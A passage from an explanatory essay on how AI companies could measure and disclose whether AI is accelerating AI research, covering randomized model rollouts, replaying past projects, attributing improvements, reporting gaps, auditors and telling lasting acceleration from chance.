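A company could measure feedback most directly by giving some randomly chosen research teams its newest model and the others the previous one. Cunningham and colleagues ask for this kind of experiment to measure how much extra capability raises productivity. When a new model is ready for internal use, the company could randomize the order in which teams receive it and still give it to everyone within a month or two. Randomizing by team is better than randomizing by individual because colleagues share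 code and ideas.

The two models should differ by more than a single small update. Suppose the company wants to know whether each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research 9% more productive, the estimate for recent years, or 15%, the estimated threshold for a self-sustaining loop. If the time that comparable projects take typically varies by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, the company would need about 5,500 projects with each model to have an 80% chance of telling these apart when the models are one point apart. It would need only about 220 with each if the models were five points apart. A company with thousands of researchers could manage that if the projects were short, though short projects would miss any effect the models have on how researchers choose a research direction.

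Withholding AI altogether would measure its total contribution, but the result would be harder to interpret. METR found that some developers refused to take part in such a study. Those who agreed would still be using software that AI had written earlier, so the study would understate AI's contribution. They might also be out of practice at writing code by hand, which would push the estimate up.

A company could also repeat its past research with successive models. It would choose finished but unpublished projects, give each model the original starting code and budget, and record the cost of matching the researchers' result. Burtsev similarly defines research capability as the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to the same standard at constant prices. If the cost per project were $8,000 with the first model, $4,000 with the second and $1,000 with the third, it would have halved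 once with the second model and twice more with the third.

These repeats avoid the problem of growing staff and budgets, but they would overstate what AI can do on new problems. The question behind a finished project is already known to be worth asking, and a company may have trained its models on its own code and documents. The difficulty of an old project also stays fixed, while each new problem may be harder than the last. The loop can sustain itself only if AI reduces the resources research needs faster than harder problems increase them, so the company would also need to record the resources used for new discoveries.

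The company could also trace the source of each improvement in a new model by recording, for every change in the final recipe, who or what proposed the idea, designed the experiment and decided to adopt the result. It could then train a smaller model without the changes that AI had proposed. If all the changes together made training three times as efficient, and the changes proposed by people made it 1.8 times as efficient on their own, AI's proposals would account for a little under half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

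Such records would also show what share of AI's potential gains reaches the next model, one of the quantities in Burtsev's reproduction number. Tracing alone can't show whether people would have found the same improvements a month later, so it works best alongside an experiment with different models.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving teams random compute budgets, which would help show whether experiments are the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying labour at random, using AI labour because it is cheaper than moving people between teams.

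All of these studies could miss work that is hard to measure. Epoch AI calls this danger "streetlighting", after the habit of looking for lost keys only where the light is good. It compiled its list of AI research tasks partly to show which parts of the job a rising score covers. An experiment on making code faster, for example, would cover little of the work of choosing a research direction.

### What companies disclose

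Outsiders can't do most of this analysis yet. In October 2026, a paper from the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated. AI laboratories and chip companies also don't systematically report how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. No company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

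The RAND paper also introduces a taxonomy of activities related to recursive self-improvement. Shared categories matter because one company may call something "automated research" that another would call coding assistance. The scheme that Chen and colleagues use for their survey, for example, would distinguish a company that lets AI tune the software around a model from one that lets AI run experiments on training methods.

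Cunningham and colleagues ask for more specific data. The largest gaps are in how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They calculate growth in research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending.

Suppose staff and experiments each grow threefold in a year while the compute for AI researchers grows 100-fold. If AI researchers account for 1% of spending, total effort grows 3.1-fold. If they account for 10%, it grows 4.3-fold. If efficiency also triples that year, the return to research would be 0.97 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. Any estimate of how close the loop is to sustaining itself therefore depends heavily on AI researchers' share of spending, which is undisclosed.

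In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could fairly easily track how many researchers they have, how they divide compute between uses, and what share of research spending goes to capital. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more effort but would show what work people still do. Independent groups could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software for companies.

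Chan and colleagues also want companies to track how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems are allowed to do, and how many errors reviewers miss. These measures concern control more than speed, but they also help in judging whether apparent acceleration is real. If AI makes more decisions while reviewers miss more errors, some of that acceleration may be work that somebody will have to redo. Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure is reliable, but each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

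In September 2026 OpenAI proposed international technical standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report. The standards would include common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules for when to review human oversight immediately. Each government would decide whether to adopt them into law. OpenAI stated at the time that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A self-sustaining loop could exist without full automation, so this statement does not rule one out.

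By December, OpenAI had published the perplexity of its successive models, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Improvements in perplexity would be useful evidence if OpenAI also published each model's training compute, because analysts could then calculate how much of the gain came from better algorithms. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify the values because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A loop that worked mainly through reinforcement learning might therefore hardly show up in this measure.

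### Commercial secrets and false alarms

Companies have reasons to keep some of this information private, since a rival could use it to decide where to invest. But outsiders only need to know how large an improvement was and what caused it, which doesn't require enough detail to reproduce it. A company could report that its newest model cut the cost of a fixed set of projects by 40% without describing the projects. It could also publish exact compute figures a year late, although that might be too late for a useful warning.

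Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals could hide the most important change, a speedup at a single company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the others didn't change, the average would rise by only 20%, so someone with access to the individual figures would still have to check them.

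In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies should report. They want governments to consider standardised reports to officials and independent auditors, at least from companies whose models are among the best at AI research. They also suggest placing auditors inside companies, as the United States does with inspectors at nuclear power plants.

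Even with good data, a temporary speedup could sometimes be mistaken for a lasting acceleration until the easy gains run out. To tell them apart, Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording which kinds of algorithm improve fastest with AI's help. Acceleration in the basic design of models, where results are expensive to check, would be more likely to last than acceleration only in how efficiently finished models run.

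Analysts could also miss a loop that had already begun because, as Burtsev points out, a loop just above the threshold looks much like ordinary acceleration. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a delay of six months before an improvement affects research, the effect of a small extra gain would take more than three and a half years to double. Safety measures can also hide a loop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20%, which could slow research just as AI was speeding it up.

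It takes several gains to distinguish acceleration from chance. If the periods between equal gains varied purely at random, three in a row would get steadily shorter one time in six, and four in a row one time in 24. When efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability halves in almost eight months, so four halvings take about two and a half years. An accelerating loop would produce them sooner, but much of the acceleration would already have happened by then. Experiments that compare successive models could detect stronger feedback earlier, because researchers wouldn't have to wait for the gains to accumulate.
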